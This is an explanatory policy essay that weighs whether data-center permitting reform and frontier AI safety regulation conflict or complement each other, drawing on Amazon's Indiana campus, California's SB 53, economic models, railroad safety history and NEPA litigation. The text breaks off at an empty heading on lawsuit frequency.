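# Permitting Reform and AI Safety Regulation: Whether They Conflict or Complement Each Other

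## Permitting reform and AI safety regulation: what each one changes

Permitting is the process of getting the government approvals needed to build a project. Permitting reform changes law or practice to make those approvals faster, narrower or harder to challenge in court. AI safety regulation aims to prevent serious harm by putting legal duties on companies that develop AI. Those duties can include testing a model, disclosing the results, reporting incidents, submitting to audits or getting approval before release. Much of the recent legislation covers only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

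Data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models, link permitting reform to AI safety regulation. They need a great deal of electricity. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) cites a government projection that American data centers will use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, up from 176 in 2023. Politicians who want more AI therefore tend to want quicker approvals for power plants, transmission lines and the data centers themselves. Many of them also face demands to regulate AI. People disagree about whether pursuing one of these policies makes the other easier or harder.

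### One data center, from farmland to electricity

Amazon has built a very large AI data center near New Carlisle, in St. Joseph County, Indiana. The project began with a shell company, Razor5, which in 2023 paid the owners of a 640-acre parcel $1 million just for the right to survey it, according to the local public radio station WVPE (2024). Reports differ on the purchase date. WVPE wrote in April 2024 that Razor5 had not yet bought any land, while the trade publication Data Center Dynamics put the purchase of more than 600 acres in 2023.

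The project first needed a change in zoning, the local rules on what each piece of land may hold. The county council voted 8–1 to reclassify almost 640 acres from agricultural to industrial use, Data Center Dynamics reported, over the objections of residents who did not want to lose farmland. In August 2024 county officials gave the project final approval by 7–2. The terms included a 50% cut in property tax over ten years, and Amazon promised $143 million under a "community enhancement agreement". Satellite images in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) show crews clearing land on the site from February 2024, before the final approval.

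Other authorities control the water, the air and the power. In December 2024, staff of the neighboring city of South Bend (2024) presented a wastewater agreement for the data center to the city's Board of Public Works. They also worked with Amazon on a permit that governs industrial discharges into the sewers. The state issued an air permit in May 2025. Data centers usually keep backup generators on site, and because generators pollute, adding one can require a new decision. In September 2026, the Indiana Department of Environmental Management opened a 30-day comment period on Amazon's request to add two generators and modify others (*Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment*, 2026). The agency has no authority over zoning, odor or noise, and the notice refers people with those complaints to local officials.

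The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission approved the terms on which the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, connects customers that contract for at least 70 megawatts at one site or 150 across a company. The terms are meant to make these customers pay for the grid upgrades they cause. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a state consumer advocate had signed the underlying settlement. The utility expected its peak load in Indiana to rise from 2,800 megawatts to more than 7,000 by 2030. Amazon's first seven buildings were running by June 2025, and by October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the site's computing equipment at 1,037 megawatts.

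All of these approvals came from a county, a city or the state. This is typical because states hold most of the authority over where data centers and power plants go. The Congressional Research Service lists the exceptions. A new nuclear plant needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an interstate gas pipeline needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and a project on federal land needs consent from the agency that manages it. Filling in a federally protected wetland or stream generally requires a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers.

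The wetland rule applied to the third campus Amazon planned at New Carlisle. The Hoosier Environmental Council (2026), an Indiana group that opposes the campus, reported in August 2026 that Amazon had asked to permanently destroy 4.51 acres of wetland and 3,986 feet of stream. Neither the Corps nor the state, which must certify the effect on water quality, had decided by then, according to the group. Such a federal permit can also trigger an environmental review, in which the agency studies a project's effects before it decides.

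Indiana is not the only state that splits the decision among many bodies. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), subtitled "No single agency approves a data center," lists about ten with some part in the process. The Hoosier Environmental Council complains that separate permits and staged construction have let Amazon's campuses largely escape comprehensive environmental review, while developers' lawyers worry about the number of places where a project can get stuck. In Stanford Law School's *Getting to Yes*, Michael Schmitz and Catherine Atkin write that the obligations most likely to halt a data center concern energy and the environment rather than zoning, and that each has its own enforcer and timetable.

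Permitting reform can change any of these steps, and proposals differ in which ones they target. Law professor Zachary Liscow's four-part plan, summarized on the blog Conversable Economist, would limit the grounds and time for lawsuits against permits, give agencies more staff and better data, involve the public earlier, and let communities make binding deals with developers in which they accept compensation and give up the right to sue. Amazon's payment to St. Joseph County resembles the compensation part of such a deal, though Data Center Dynamics mentions no waiver of lawsuits. Other reformers would set deadlines for agencies or exempt whole classes of projects from review.

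A federal reform mostly changes the federal steps. Congress could shorten the Corps' decision on the Indiana wetland, but the 8–1 vote on farmland was the county's. Grid connection falls between the two, since utilities and states have handled it without a standard federal process. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators it regulates to examine their rules for large customers. The law firm McGuireWoods welcomed the order but called it incomplete. The newest federal statute is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which was signed in December 2026, according to the White House announcement *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026).

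### One frontier model, from training to release

Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses them. Suppose a developer in Anthropic's position sets out to train a new model there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into six stages, and a safety rule could apply at each one.

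The developer first collects and cleans data, mostly text and images from the internet. It can filter out dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, and a regulator could require that or ask for a record of the data used. During pre-training, the model then learns patterns from the data as tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run for weeks or months. This stage uses the most computing power, and many laws define which models they cover based on it.

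California's frontier AI law, SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Epoch AI rates the chips at the Indiana site at about 1.62 × 10^21 simple operations per second. At that rate, they would reach the threshold in roughly 17 hours. A real training run would take longer, because chips don't sustain their rated speed, training often uses more demanding arithmetic, and a company splits its chips among many jobs. Still, one campus could plausibly produce many models that California would count as frontier models.

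A company becomes a "frontier developer" under this law when it starts such a training run, so a legislature could impose duties on it before the model exists. Proposals of this kind include safety tests during and after training. In the third stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the model's behavior with examples and feedback, and tests it repeatedly. In the fourth stage, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window and filters that block harmful requests. Rules at these stages would typically cover which tests to run, who runs them and who sees the results.

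The fifth stage is deployment, which can happen twice. Developers often use a new model internally, to write code or do research, before any customer sees it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces a weakness here to ordinary product law, which assumes that risk begins when a product reaches the market. Rules built on that assumption may miss a model that already does important work inside the company. California's law does cover some internal use. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The contents of that summary are still unsettled. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose four headings: what the model can do, how the company uses it,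 what safeguards it has and who is responsible.

California requires developers to publish a report on a model when they release it publicly, and large developers must summarize their risk assessments in it. The release does not need the state's approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a stricter system, which it calls a "release gate". A regulator would review independent tests and could ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training before authorizing the model. This is approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has judged the evidence about it. The difference matters most for models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download, because nobody can recall those models after release.

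The last stage is monitoring and updating. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Why a government can choose either one

Almost none of the decisions in the Indiana case concern what the computers do. The county council ruled on land use, and the state's air permit covers what the site emits, whether the chips train a chatbot or store photographs. California's definition, by contrast, counts computing operations, regardless of where the chips are or how long the building took to approve.

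That leaves a government four options, and the United States has examples of most of them. President Trump's July 2025 executive order on data center permitting aimed to speed up construction of data centers and their power supply, without placing any safety duty on model developers. New York has done the opposite. It has a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, and its governor ordered a temporary moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, according to AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a guide from a construction industry association. A government could also do both, speeding up permits and regulating AI safety, or do neither, keeping its existing permits and relying on developers' voluntary safety policies, which 12 companies published or updated in 2025.

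Data centers are the one physical place where permitting and AI safety rules could both apply. The owner of the chips knows who rents them, and some researchers want to use that knowledge to regulate AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government should make cloud companies check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. Others would have cloud companies keep records, verify developers' claims and help enforce the rules. Such duties would fall on the data center's owner but govern how the building is used, so Amazon could satisfy every permit in Indiana and still have to meet them.

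### Two meanings of "complement" and "conflict"

Two policies are complements if adopting one makes the other more effective or easier to pass, and they conflict if it makes the other less effective or harder to pass. Effects on a policy's effectiveness and on its chances of passing need separate arguments, because showing one does not show the other.

The economic sense concerns payoffs. Let B(p, s) be the net benefit to society, where p is 1 if the government adopts permitting reform and 0 if it does not, and s does the same for AI safety regulation. The policies are economic complements if

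B(1,1) − B(0,1) > B(1,0) − B(0,0).

Permitting reform and AI safety regulation complement each other if reform adds more benefit with safety rules in place than without them. In that case, reform also raises the benefit of safety rules by the same amount. The policies conflict if reform adds less benefit with safety rules in place.

Two policies can conflict under this definition and still both be worth adopting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that permitting reform alone is worth 10 and safety rules alone are worth 4, for a sum of 14. If both together are worth 20, they are complements. If both together are worth 11, they conflict, because each reduces the other's benefit. The government should still adopt both, since 11 is more than 10. Whether they conflict can also depend on whose benefits go into B, because a developer, a household paying electricity bills and a possible victim of an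 AI accident would assign different numbers.

Two policies are complements in the political sense if passing one, or putting it in the same bill, raises the chance that the other passes. One policy may help the other pass without the reverse being true, and the order can matter. Lawmakers who accept safety rules in exchange for faster permits have less reason to do so once they already have the permits. Policies can also be complements in one sense and conflict in the other. Safety rules might make new data centers more valuable while driving away the legislators whose votes the permitting bill needs.

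Arguments about AI policy often shift between these meanings. In *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, Brundage discusses the broader tension between AI innovation and safety. He argues that competition pushes companies to cut corners, and looks for measures that would make the two goals "synergistic". One is a federal safety law that would preempt, or override, the growing patchwork of state laws. The economic argument for it is that a single clear rule helps companies plan, which is separate from whether such a law could get enough votes. Brundage also warns that sometimes "policies that make sense in isolation don't make sense when combined".

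### The abundance movement

Much of the American case for permitting reform now comes from the abundance movement, a loose political current that blames scarce housing, energy and infrastructure on procedures that block building. It is named after *Abundance*, a book that the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson wrote mainly for their own side, the American left. AEI's *Two Cheers for Abundance* (2026), a sympathetic critique from a center-right think tank, highlights the diagnosis that legal process has become a set of vetoes for activists. Its example is a $42.5 billion program that Congress funded in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. Officials attached conditions on union labor, wages, minority-owned contractors and climate, and each one made the networks slower and more expensive to build. *Two Cheers for Abundance* disagrees with Klein and Thompson's wish for a more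 capable state, which it argues special interests would capture. It favors replacing advance rules with liability for harms that actually occur. Readers who agree will probably dislike a release gate for AI models, while those who want capable agencies could favor both a well-staffed AI regulator and quick building permits.

In *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, written for Third Way, a center-left American think tank, Mike Sexton proposes some permitting reform and some AI safety regulation. He wants lawmakers to loosen permitting for clean, steady sources of power for data centers and to set aside federal land for the centers themselves. He also wants a single federal standard for AI regulation, more money for agencies that defend critical infrastructure against rogue AI, and partnerships with companies to check that models behave as intended. He rejects licensing of AI developers because he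 thinks it would protect companies already established in the market. Most of his safety measures give funding and duties to government rather than to developers, so the program goes further on permitting than on AI safety regulation in the strict sense.

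## The two arguments and how to test them

Whether faster permits and AI safety rules help each other depends a good deal on how the rules affect adoption, the use of AI by people, companies and governments. If the rules lead more hospitals, banks and agencies to use AI, the country needs more data centers, and a reform that gets them built sooner is worth more. If the rules slow adoption, some new data centers would stand half idle, and the reform is worth less. So whether people see the two policies as economic complements or as in conflict should tend to depend on whether they think safety rules speed or slow adoption.

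Each camp's argument bundles three mechanisms, and any one of them could hold while the others fail.

### How safety rules could speed adoption

"The Market for 'Lemons'", a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, describes one mechanism using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on offer gets worse and buyers lower their offers again. In the extreme case nobody trades, although buyers would have paid for a good car.

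Suppose a hospital would pay $100,000 for a reliable AI system to read its scans and $20,000 for an unreliable one. If it cannot tell them apart and thinks half the systems on sale are reliable, it will pay at most $60,000. A developer who needs $70,000 to cover the cost of a reliable system stays out of the market. The hospital then realizes that only unreliable systems remain and offers no more than $20,000. A rule that made developers test their systems and publish honest results would let the reliable developer sell.

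Warranties, reputation and private certifiers can also inform buyers, which is why people still buy used cars. A rule helps only if it requires measuring something the buyer cares about. California's frontier law concentrates on catastrophic harm, whose victims would mostly be strangers to the hospital. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon reveals little about whether it reads scans correctly. The lemons argument therefore supports reliability testing much better than it supports rules on catastrophic risk.

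Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, made a related argument in October 2024, when he presented the government's first National Security Memorandum on AI at the National Defense University. He said trustworthy systems would make the government faster because "uncertainty breeds caution," and people who lack confidence in a system's safety are slower to experiment with it. He was talking about military and intelligence agencies, and the risk framework that came with the memorandum bound those agencies as users of AI. It did not put duties on the companies that develop it.

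Officials who briefed reporters put more weight on legal uncertainty. One, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI*, said agencies experiment less when law and policy don't make clear what they may do. An official who guesses wrong may be in serious trouble, while one who waits usually is not, so a vague rule can have the same effect as a ban. The framework lists forbidden uses, such as removing humans from the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and "high impact" uses that need special care, which should make the remaining uses easier to approve. The official said the government had already seen this effect but offered no figures.

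Companies face a similar problem. If a court might hold a bank liable for its chatbot's advice, and nobody knows by what standard, the bank's lawyers may well advise against using the chatbot. A statute that spells out the required tests lets them check whether it complies. This works only if the statute is clear and companies don't face fifty different state versions. A law that requires "reasonable" safety and leaves the meaning to later lawsuits could easily add uncertainty.

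The remaining mechanism is political. In 2025, as President Trump's advisers prepared an AI Action Plan, writers at Just Security, an online publication on law and security, warned of a "Chernobyl moment" for AI, in which one large disaster, perhaps a cyberattack or an engineered disease, could turn the public against the whole technology and lead to restrictive rules. Their precedent is nuclear power, whose expansion stalled after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites the same history and calls effective risk management "a prerequisite" for progress.

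Both groups propose fairly light measures. The Just Security article proposes that government experts test advanced models, along with a central system for reporting AI incidents and response plans agreed with industry. Egan and colleagues add whistleblower protections and a plan for compulsory testing if voluntary cooperation proves inadequate. Someone could fully accept the backlash argument and still oppose a release gate. The argument also holds only if the rules would prevent an accident, or at least make one less likely. Nuclear history suggests that the public may punish an entire industry for one disaster, but it isn't evidence of how well tests of AI models work.

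### Did safety rules make trains faster?

As historical evidence, Sullivan offered only the early railroads, where he said safety standards let trains run faster thanks to greater "certainty, confidence, and compatibility". He didn't name a law, but the closest American match is the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which required power brakes and automatic couplers on trains. The Act's history supports part of his claim.

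Before power brakes, brakemen on freight trains worked hand brakes from the tops of moving cars. George Westinghouse's air brake let the engineer brake the whole train from the locomotive. Trains could then stop quickly, which made rail travel safer and faster, according to EBSCO's *Westinghouse Patents His Air Brake*. Railroads fitted it to passenger trains without a federal mandate. By 1889, about 92% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, compared with fewer than 8% of freight cars, according to Usselman's *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (1984).

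Freight was harder because railroads constantly exchanged freight cars. A company that paid for brakes on its own cars would find those cars in trains with other companies' cars that had none. On a long train, the brakes also gripped at the front well before the rear, and railroad managers complained of shocks. The Master Car-Builders' Association, a trade body, ran trials on the Burlington railroad, and in 1887 Westinghouse altered the valves and enlarged the air pipe so that the brakes acted much more quickly. Usselman concludes that most railroads equipped their freight trains with the brakes only after they had found ways to act together on technical change.

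Much of this happened before Congress acted. Aldrich writes in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that railroads began deploying the new freight brakes and couplers after 1888, for productivity as well as safety. By 1891, 75% to 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to research notes hosted by Stanford University. The Northern Pacific may not have been typical, since common ownership among the western railroads made joint action easier.

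McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, a history for the Federal Railroad Administration, writes that railroads in the 1880s generally opposed safety laws because of the cost and because they expected the laws to reduce efficiency. After states passed conflicting laws, some in the industry began to ask for a single federal standard. The 1893 Act gave railroads until January 1898 to install brakes and couplers. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which enforced the law, extended the deadline at the railroads' request, and the requirements took full effect only in August 1900.

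The Act probably made railroad work safer. In 1893, accidents while coupling and uncoupling cars killed 310 trainmen and injured 8,753. In 1908 they killed 198 and injured 3,116, although railroads employed over 50 percent more trainmen. McDonald's figures imply that injuries fell from about 49 per thousand trainmen to about 11. Some of the improvement came from equipment that railroads would have bought anyway, and changes in accident reporting make the numbers harder to compare.

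The link to speed is weaker. Railroad managers in the 1880s disagreed about the value of faster freight trains, and Usselman cites the economic historian Albert Fishlow, who found that air brakes raised productivity much less than innovations such as steel rails. Any speed gains came from the brake itself and from the standards the railroads had begun to settle together, and the law made the remaining railroads conform. Compatibility is thus the best-supported part of Sullivan's sentence, because brakes on one company's cars were more useful once every other company had them.

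This may not apply well to AI, because a bank's chatbot works just as well if a competitor's model has no safeguards. But if an accident at one AI developer could turn the public against all of them, a common rule would serve a purpose similar to that of common brakes.

In the June 2026 policy brief *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier draws the opposite lesson from the railroads. He points out that Americans had laid around 150,000 miles of track before Congress began setting safety standards in earnest, and that the 1893 Act succeeded because it addressed a specific problem for which there was evidence. He thinks government should first let a technology spread, then respond to proven harms, and then generalize the rules that work.

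His own account of steamboats shows how harmful that can be. Congress passed a safety law in 1838 that regulated engineers, when the main danger was the boilers, and took 14 years to correct the mistake. By then explosions had killed about 3,500 people. Frazier reasonably takes this as a lesson about rules written without good evidence. But researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had identified boilers as the right target, and their work did not reach Congress. The episode therefore also supports building up government expertise early, as Egan and colleagues propose.

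### How safety rules could slow adoption

Frazier made the opposing case more directly in an earlier essay, *From Paralysis to Progress*, written while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. Frazier applies the abundance movement's ideas to AI and argues that more procedure takes more time, makes outcomes less predictable and increases legal burdens.

Delay is the simplest of his mechanisms. If a regulator takes three months to review a model, everyone who would have used it waits three months too. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, add a less obvious harm. Developers learn which approaches are safe partly by trying them, so an early rule may block the work that would have solved the safety problem. A cap on model size, for example, could hold back larger models that might turn out to be easier to control.

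For this reason, Bryan and Teodoridis prefer to make companies liable for harm after it happens, and would reserve advance restrictions for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. They also accept that companies will race to market if they don't have to pay for the harm they cause. Liability falls short in the worst cases, because a company cannot pay for damage larger than everything it owns.

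The delay argument and the backlash argument pull against each other, and a short calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose a safety rule delays deployment by *d* years, and an accident would stop deployment for *L* years. Without the rule the chance of such a stoppage is *p*, and with the rule it is *q*. The expected time lost is *pL* without the rule and *d + qL* with it. The rule speeds deployment on balance if

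p − q > d/L.

If a rule causes a three-month delay (*d* = 0.25) and a stoppage would last five years (*L* = 5), the rule must cut the chance of a stoppage by more than 5 percentage points to save time on average. A cut from 12% to 6% is enough. If the chance was initially only 4%, even a rule that eliminated it would add more delay than it prevented. The table gives the cut needed, in percentage points, for other invented values.

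| Delay from the rule | 2-year stoppage | 5-year stoppage | 10-year stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 months | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 year | 50 | 20 | 10 |

The formula assumes that the delay happens only once. If developers had to wait for the regulator to clear each model before starting the next, four releases would cause a year's delay in total, and the threshold in the five-year case would rise to 20 points. The formula also assumes that a backlash stops deployment completely. A backlash that halved deployment for five years would count as 2.5 lost years, raising the threshold from 5 points to 10.

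Some measures shorten the stoppage instead of making it less likely. Egan and colleagues expect that well-practiced incident response would keep a single setback from causing panic. If the chance of an accident stayed at 10% but the stoppage shrank from five years to two, the expected time lost would fall by 3.6 months, slightly more than the three-month delay.

Nobody knows *p* or *q* for AI, and much of the disagreement between the camps is about these two numbers. The calculation also counts only time, and a rule that slows adoption could still be worth having for the lives it saves.

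Frazier's essay also discusses the burden on small firms. Some compliance costs are about the same for small and large companies, because both need a lawyer, an auditor and a set of documents. For example, a $2 million cost would be 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 million a year, but 0.02% for one that takes in $10 billion. Frazier expects that many startups would give up their projects, move to places with lighter rules, or sell themselves to larger companies. He gives no figures for what AI laws cost.

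Legislators can soften this effect by exempting small firms. California imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom the same $2 million would be at most 0.4% of revenue. Higher costs for startups would reduce adoption only indirectly, because customers could still buy from the large companies. Weaker competition would mean higher prices and fewer products.

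Frazier's 2026 brief describes what happened after the Supreme Court struck down a steamboat monopoly in New York in the 1820s. The number of steamboats in the city rose from 6 to 43 within a year, and the fare to Albany fell from nearly $7 to less than $5. The new boats were often shoddier, and captains raced each other and strained their boilers. Easier entry increased both travel and danger, so the case gives some support to both camps.

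Frazier calls his last mechanism "procedure-induced paralysis". He lists an audit requirement then pending in New York, reporting duties in Colorado and a proposed AI agency in Vermont, and argues that each looks harmless alone but that their accumulation could stifle development. He adds that opponents can use procedures to their advantage, as in local zoning hearings, where many homeowners attend but the people who might have lived in the new housing do not. OpenAI has made a similar complaint, comparing state AI rules with California's environmental review law.

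The number of approvals matters because a project with a 95% chance of getting each of ten independent approvals has only about a 60% chance of getting all ten. This reasoning applies to the approvals an Indiana data center needs, because somebody can refuse them, but not to California's reporting duties. Reports cost money and can take time, but they become veto points only if a regulator or a court can use them to stop a model's release. The paralysis argument is therefore strongest against a rule requiring approval before release, or against laws that let many parties sue to block a product.

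Frazier supports regulating AI through rules that set measurable outcomes and let companies choose how to meet them, places to experiment under supervision, and a federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. Like him, people who favor safety rules because those rules reduce legal uncertainty want one clear standard, but they disagree with him about how strict it should be.

### Two economic models of AI safety rules

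Two recent papers formally analyze how companies might respond to a safety rule. Both divide the industry into a company that makes a general-purpose AI model and companies that adapt it for particular uses, such as medicine or travel booking.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) starts with one model maker and one adapter. The two first agree on how to share revenue. The model maker then sets the product's initial level of safety, and the adapter can raise it further. A regulator may set a minimum level for either company or both. Revenue grows in proportion to the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each extra step costs more than the last.

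With the simplest numbers and an equal split of revenue, each company adds 0.25 without regulation, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. Suppose the regulator then sets a minimum of 0.49 that applies only to the adapter. Although the product was already safer than that, the model maker can now invest nothing, because the adapter must do all the work or leave the market. The adapter stays for almost no profit, the model maker's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49. By the same arithmetic, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 would lower safety in this example, by as much as a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires however the companies share the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

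Requirements on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the model maker must reach 0.5 and the adapter must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without any rule. A promise between them would not achieve this. Once the model maker had built to 0.5, the adapter would do better to stop at 0.75, and the model maker, expecting this, would invest less. A legal requirement makes the adapter's promise credible. Rules could also help an industry in this way, which might explain why some companies ask for regulation.

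The model leaves out most of what the two camps argue about. It assumes that revenue depends on actual safety, so buyers can already judge quality and the lemons problem never arises. It also assumes full compliance, no accidents that harm outsiders, and no backlash. Still, it gives a reason to avoid laws that regulate only the uses of AI and set a low safety standard.

The backfiring result does not hold in the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). The paper considers one model provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such accidents lose the agencies money and damage their reputations, and they become rarer as the provider and the agencies spend more on safety training. The provider invests first, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then add their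 own safety training and compete for customers.

Competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit, since each gains an advantage over its rivals by having fewer accidents. The provider may spend too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value its work creates. In this model, a minimum standard for either the firms or the provider never lowers total safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to the simpler cost function in their model and to its not representing competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too, because Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after it has invested, so spending less on safety would weaken its bargaining position.

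Tsoy's results bear more directly on adoption. A moderate standard for the provider can raise the industry's total profits. A very strict one reduces profits and may lead firms to stop using the AI model or the provider to leave the market. So both camps could be right, but about rules of different strictness. However, Tsoy's analysis excludes catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement. It also assumes identical firms, so it can't address the problem of small firms facing the same fixed costs as large ones. It is a better guide to rules on faulty chatbots than to frontier AI laws.

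### What each argument predicts

Other technologies and the first AI laws provide cases for testing the six mechanisms. For each mechanism, the table gives a result that would support it and one that would count against it.

| Mechanism | Result in its favor | Result against it | Most useful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can judge quality | Use rises after a regulator vouches for a product | Buyers ignore the regulator's verdict or already trust sellers | Drugs and medical devices |
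| Clear rules reduce legal uncertainty | Companies launch sooner once a law settles their duties | Launches slow down after the law, or companies still can't tell what it requires | European rules, federal review of AI models |
| Fewer accidents mean less backlash | Strict rules come before lasting public support | Opposition grows despite strict rules, or for unrelated reasons | Nuclear power, data center disputes |
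| Delay | Waiting times grow with the rule and fall when government relaxes it | Products arrive as fast as before | Environmental review, drugs, federal review of AI models |
| Fixed costs | Small firms lose ground to large ones after the rule | Small firms hold their share, or exemptions protect them | European data protection, state frontier laws |
| Veto points | Opponents use procedures to stop projects that meet the substantive standards | Projects fail mostly for lack of money or demand | Environmental review, nuclear power |

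The data center disputes are an awkward test of the backlash mechanism because people may oppose data centers for different reasons. Safety rules might calm people who fear AI and make permits easier to get, but no rule on AI models will do much to win over people who object to electricity bills, water use and noise. Where governments tie permits to conditions on AI policy, the political question is whether the condition wins more support for building than it loses.

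Simple comparisons between strict and lenient rules will be misleading in most of these cases, because governments tend to put the strictest rules on the most dangerous products. A heavily regulated technology may spread slowly because of the rules or because of the danger that prompted them. Better evidence comes from cases where a rule changed while the technology stayed much the same, or where a threshold puts similar companies under different rules.

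## Environmental review of energy projects

American arguments about delay and veto points draw heavily on environmental review. The main federal law on the subject is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. Researchers can now use decades of reviews and lawsuits to estimate how much time the law adds and what takes up that time.

### From proposal to lawsuit

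NEPA covers projects that are on federal land or water, need federal approval or use federal money, as Liscow explains in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (2025). A solar farm on private land often meets none of these conditions, so the law does not apply. NEPA could cover Amazon's third Indiana campus because of the Army Corps' wetland permit.

The agency in charge first chooses among three levels of study. If the project belongs to a type that normally does no significant harm, the agency grants a categorical exclusion, which takes little paperwork and covers about 95% of cases. If the agency doesn't know whether the harm would be significant, it writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study that leads either to a "finding of no significant impact" or to the full study, called an environmental impact statement. Agencies write full statements for fewer than 1% of the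 actions that NEPA covers, but these include most of the largest highways, pipelines and transmission lines under federal review.

For a full statement, the agency announces its plan and asks the public for comments on the project and its alternatives. It publishes a draft, takes comments again and answers them in a final version. The agency then announces its choice in a "record of decision." In 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to complete a statement and limited its length to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, not counting appendices.

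NEPA requires agencies to study and disclose environmental harm but does not forbid it. An agency that has met these requirements may approve a pipeline that will damage a river. Other laws, such as the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, limit the harm itself.

Congress wrote nothing about lawsuits into NEPA. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, trace them to a series of 1971 court decisions, above all one about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland. In that case, a federal appeals court held that judges should strictly enforce the law's procedures but leave the substance of the decision to the agency. In NEPA's first 38 months, opponents filed 363 lawsuits, and courts issued 51 injunctions stopping projects.

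Because judges defer to agencies on substance, an opponent's best argument is usually that the agency left something out. According to Bennon and Wilson, opponents look for an effect or alternative that the agency has not studied, so the agency studies everything it can think of. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 environmental impact statements, most of them shorter than 15 pages. Between 2013 and 2018, final statements averaged 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices.

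In December 2026, a new federal law cut the time opponents have to sue from up to six years to 150 days and barred courts from halting a project over a flawed review, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Before that, a judge who found a flaw would normally cancel the project's approval, but could leave it in place while the agency corrected the review.

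The difference mattered for a power line across Virginia's James River. *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favors permitting reform, describes the case. The utility, Dominion Energy, spent more than seven years getting permits and switched the line on in February 2019. Three days later, a federal appeals court ruled that the Army Corps should have done a fuller study, partly because critics had faulted the simulated photographs of the towers. The court canceled the permit for 17 towers that already stood in the river and helped supply 600,000 people, without finding that the line would do unacceptable harm. After the appeals court amended its order, a lower-court judge let the line run while the Corps did the extra study, which was still unfinished in early 2026.

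### How California's law came to cover private housing

California passed its own version, the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), later in 1970. It required state and local agencies to report on the environmental effects of projects they intended to carry out, which seemed to mean public works such as roads and dams. Opponents of a condominium development in Mammoth Lakes sued Mono County for permitting the development without a report. In *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors* (1972), the California Supreme Court held that the law also covered private projects that need a government permit. The legislature added that rule to the statute later that year.

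The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) reaches many more projects than the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) because almost every building needs a local permit and few need a federal one. CEQA exempts approvals that leave officials no discretion, but California cities have kept discretion over many apartment buildings and subdivisions. Neighbors could therefore sue over the environmental review of housing that complied with local zoning. Unlike NEPA, CEQA also requires agencies to impose feasible measures to reduce significant harm, or formally find that the project's benefits outweigh it. In 2025 the legislature exempted much new housing in already built-up areas.

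### How often opponents sue, and how long it takes

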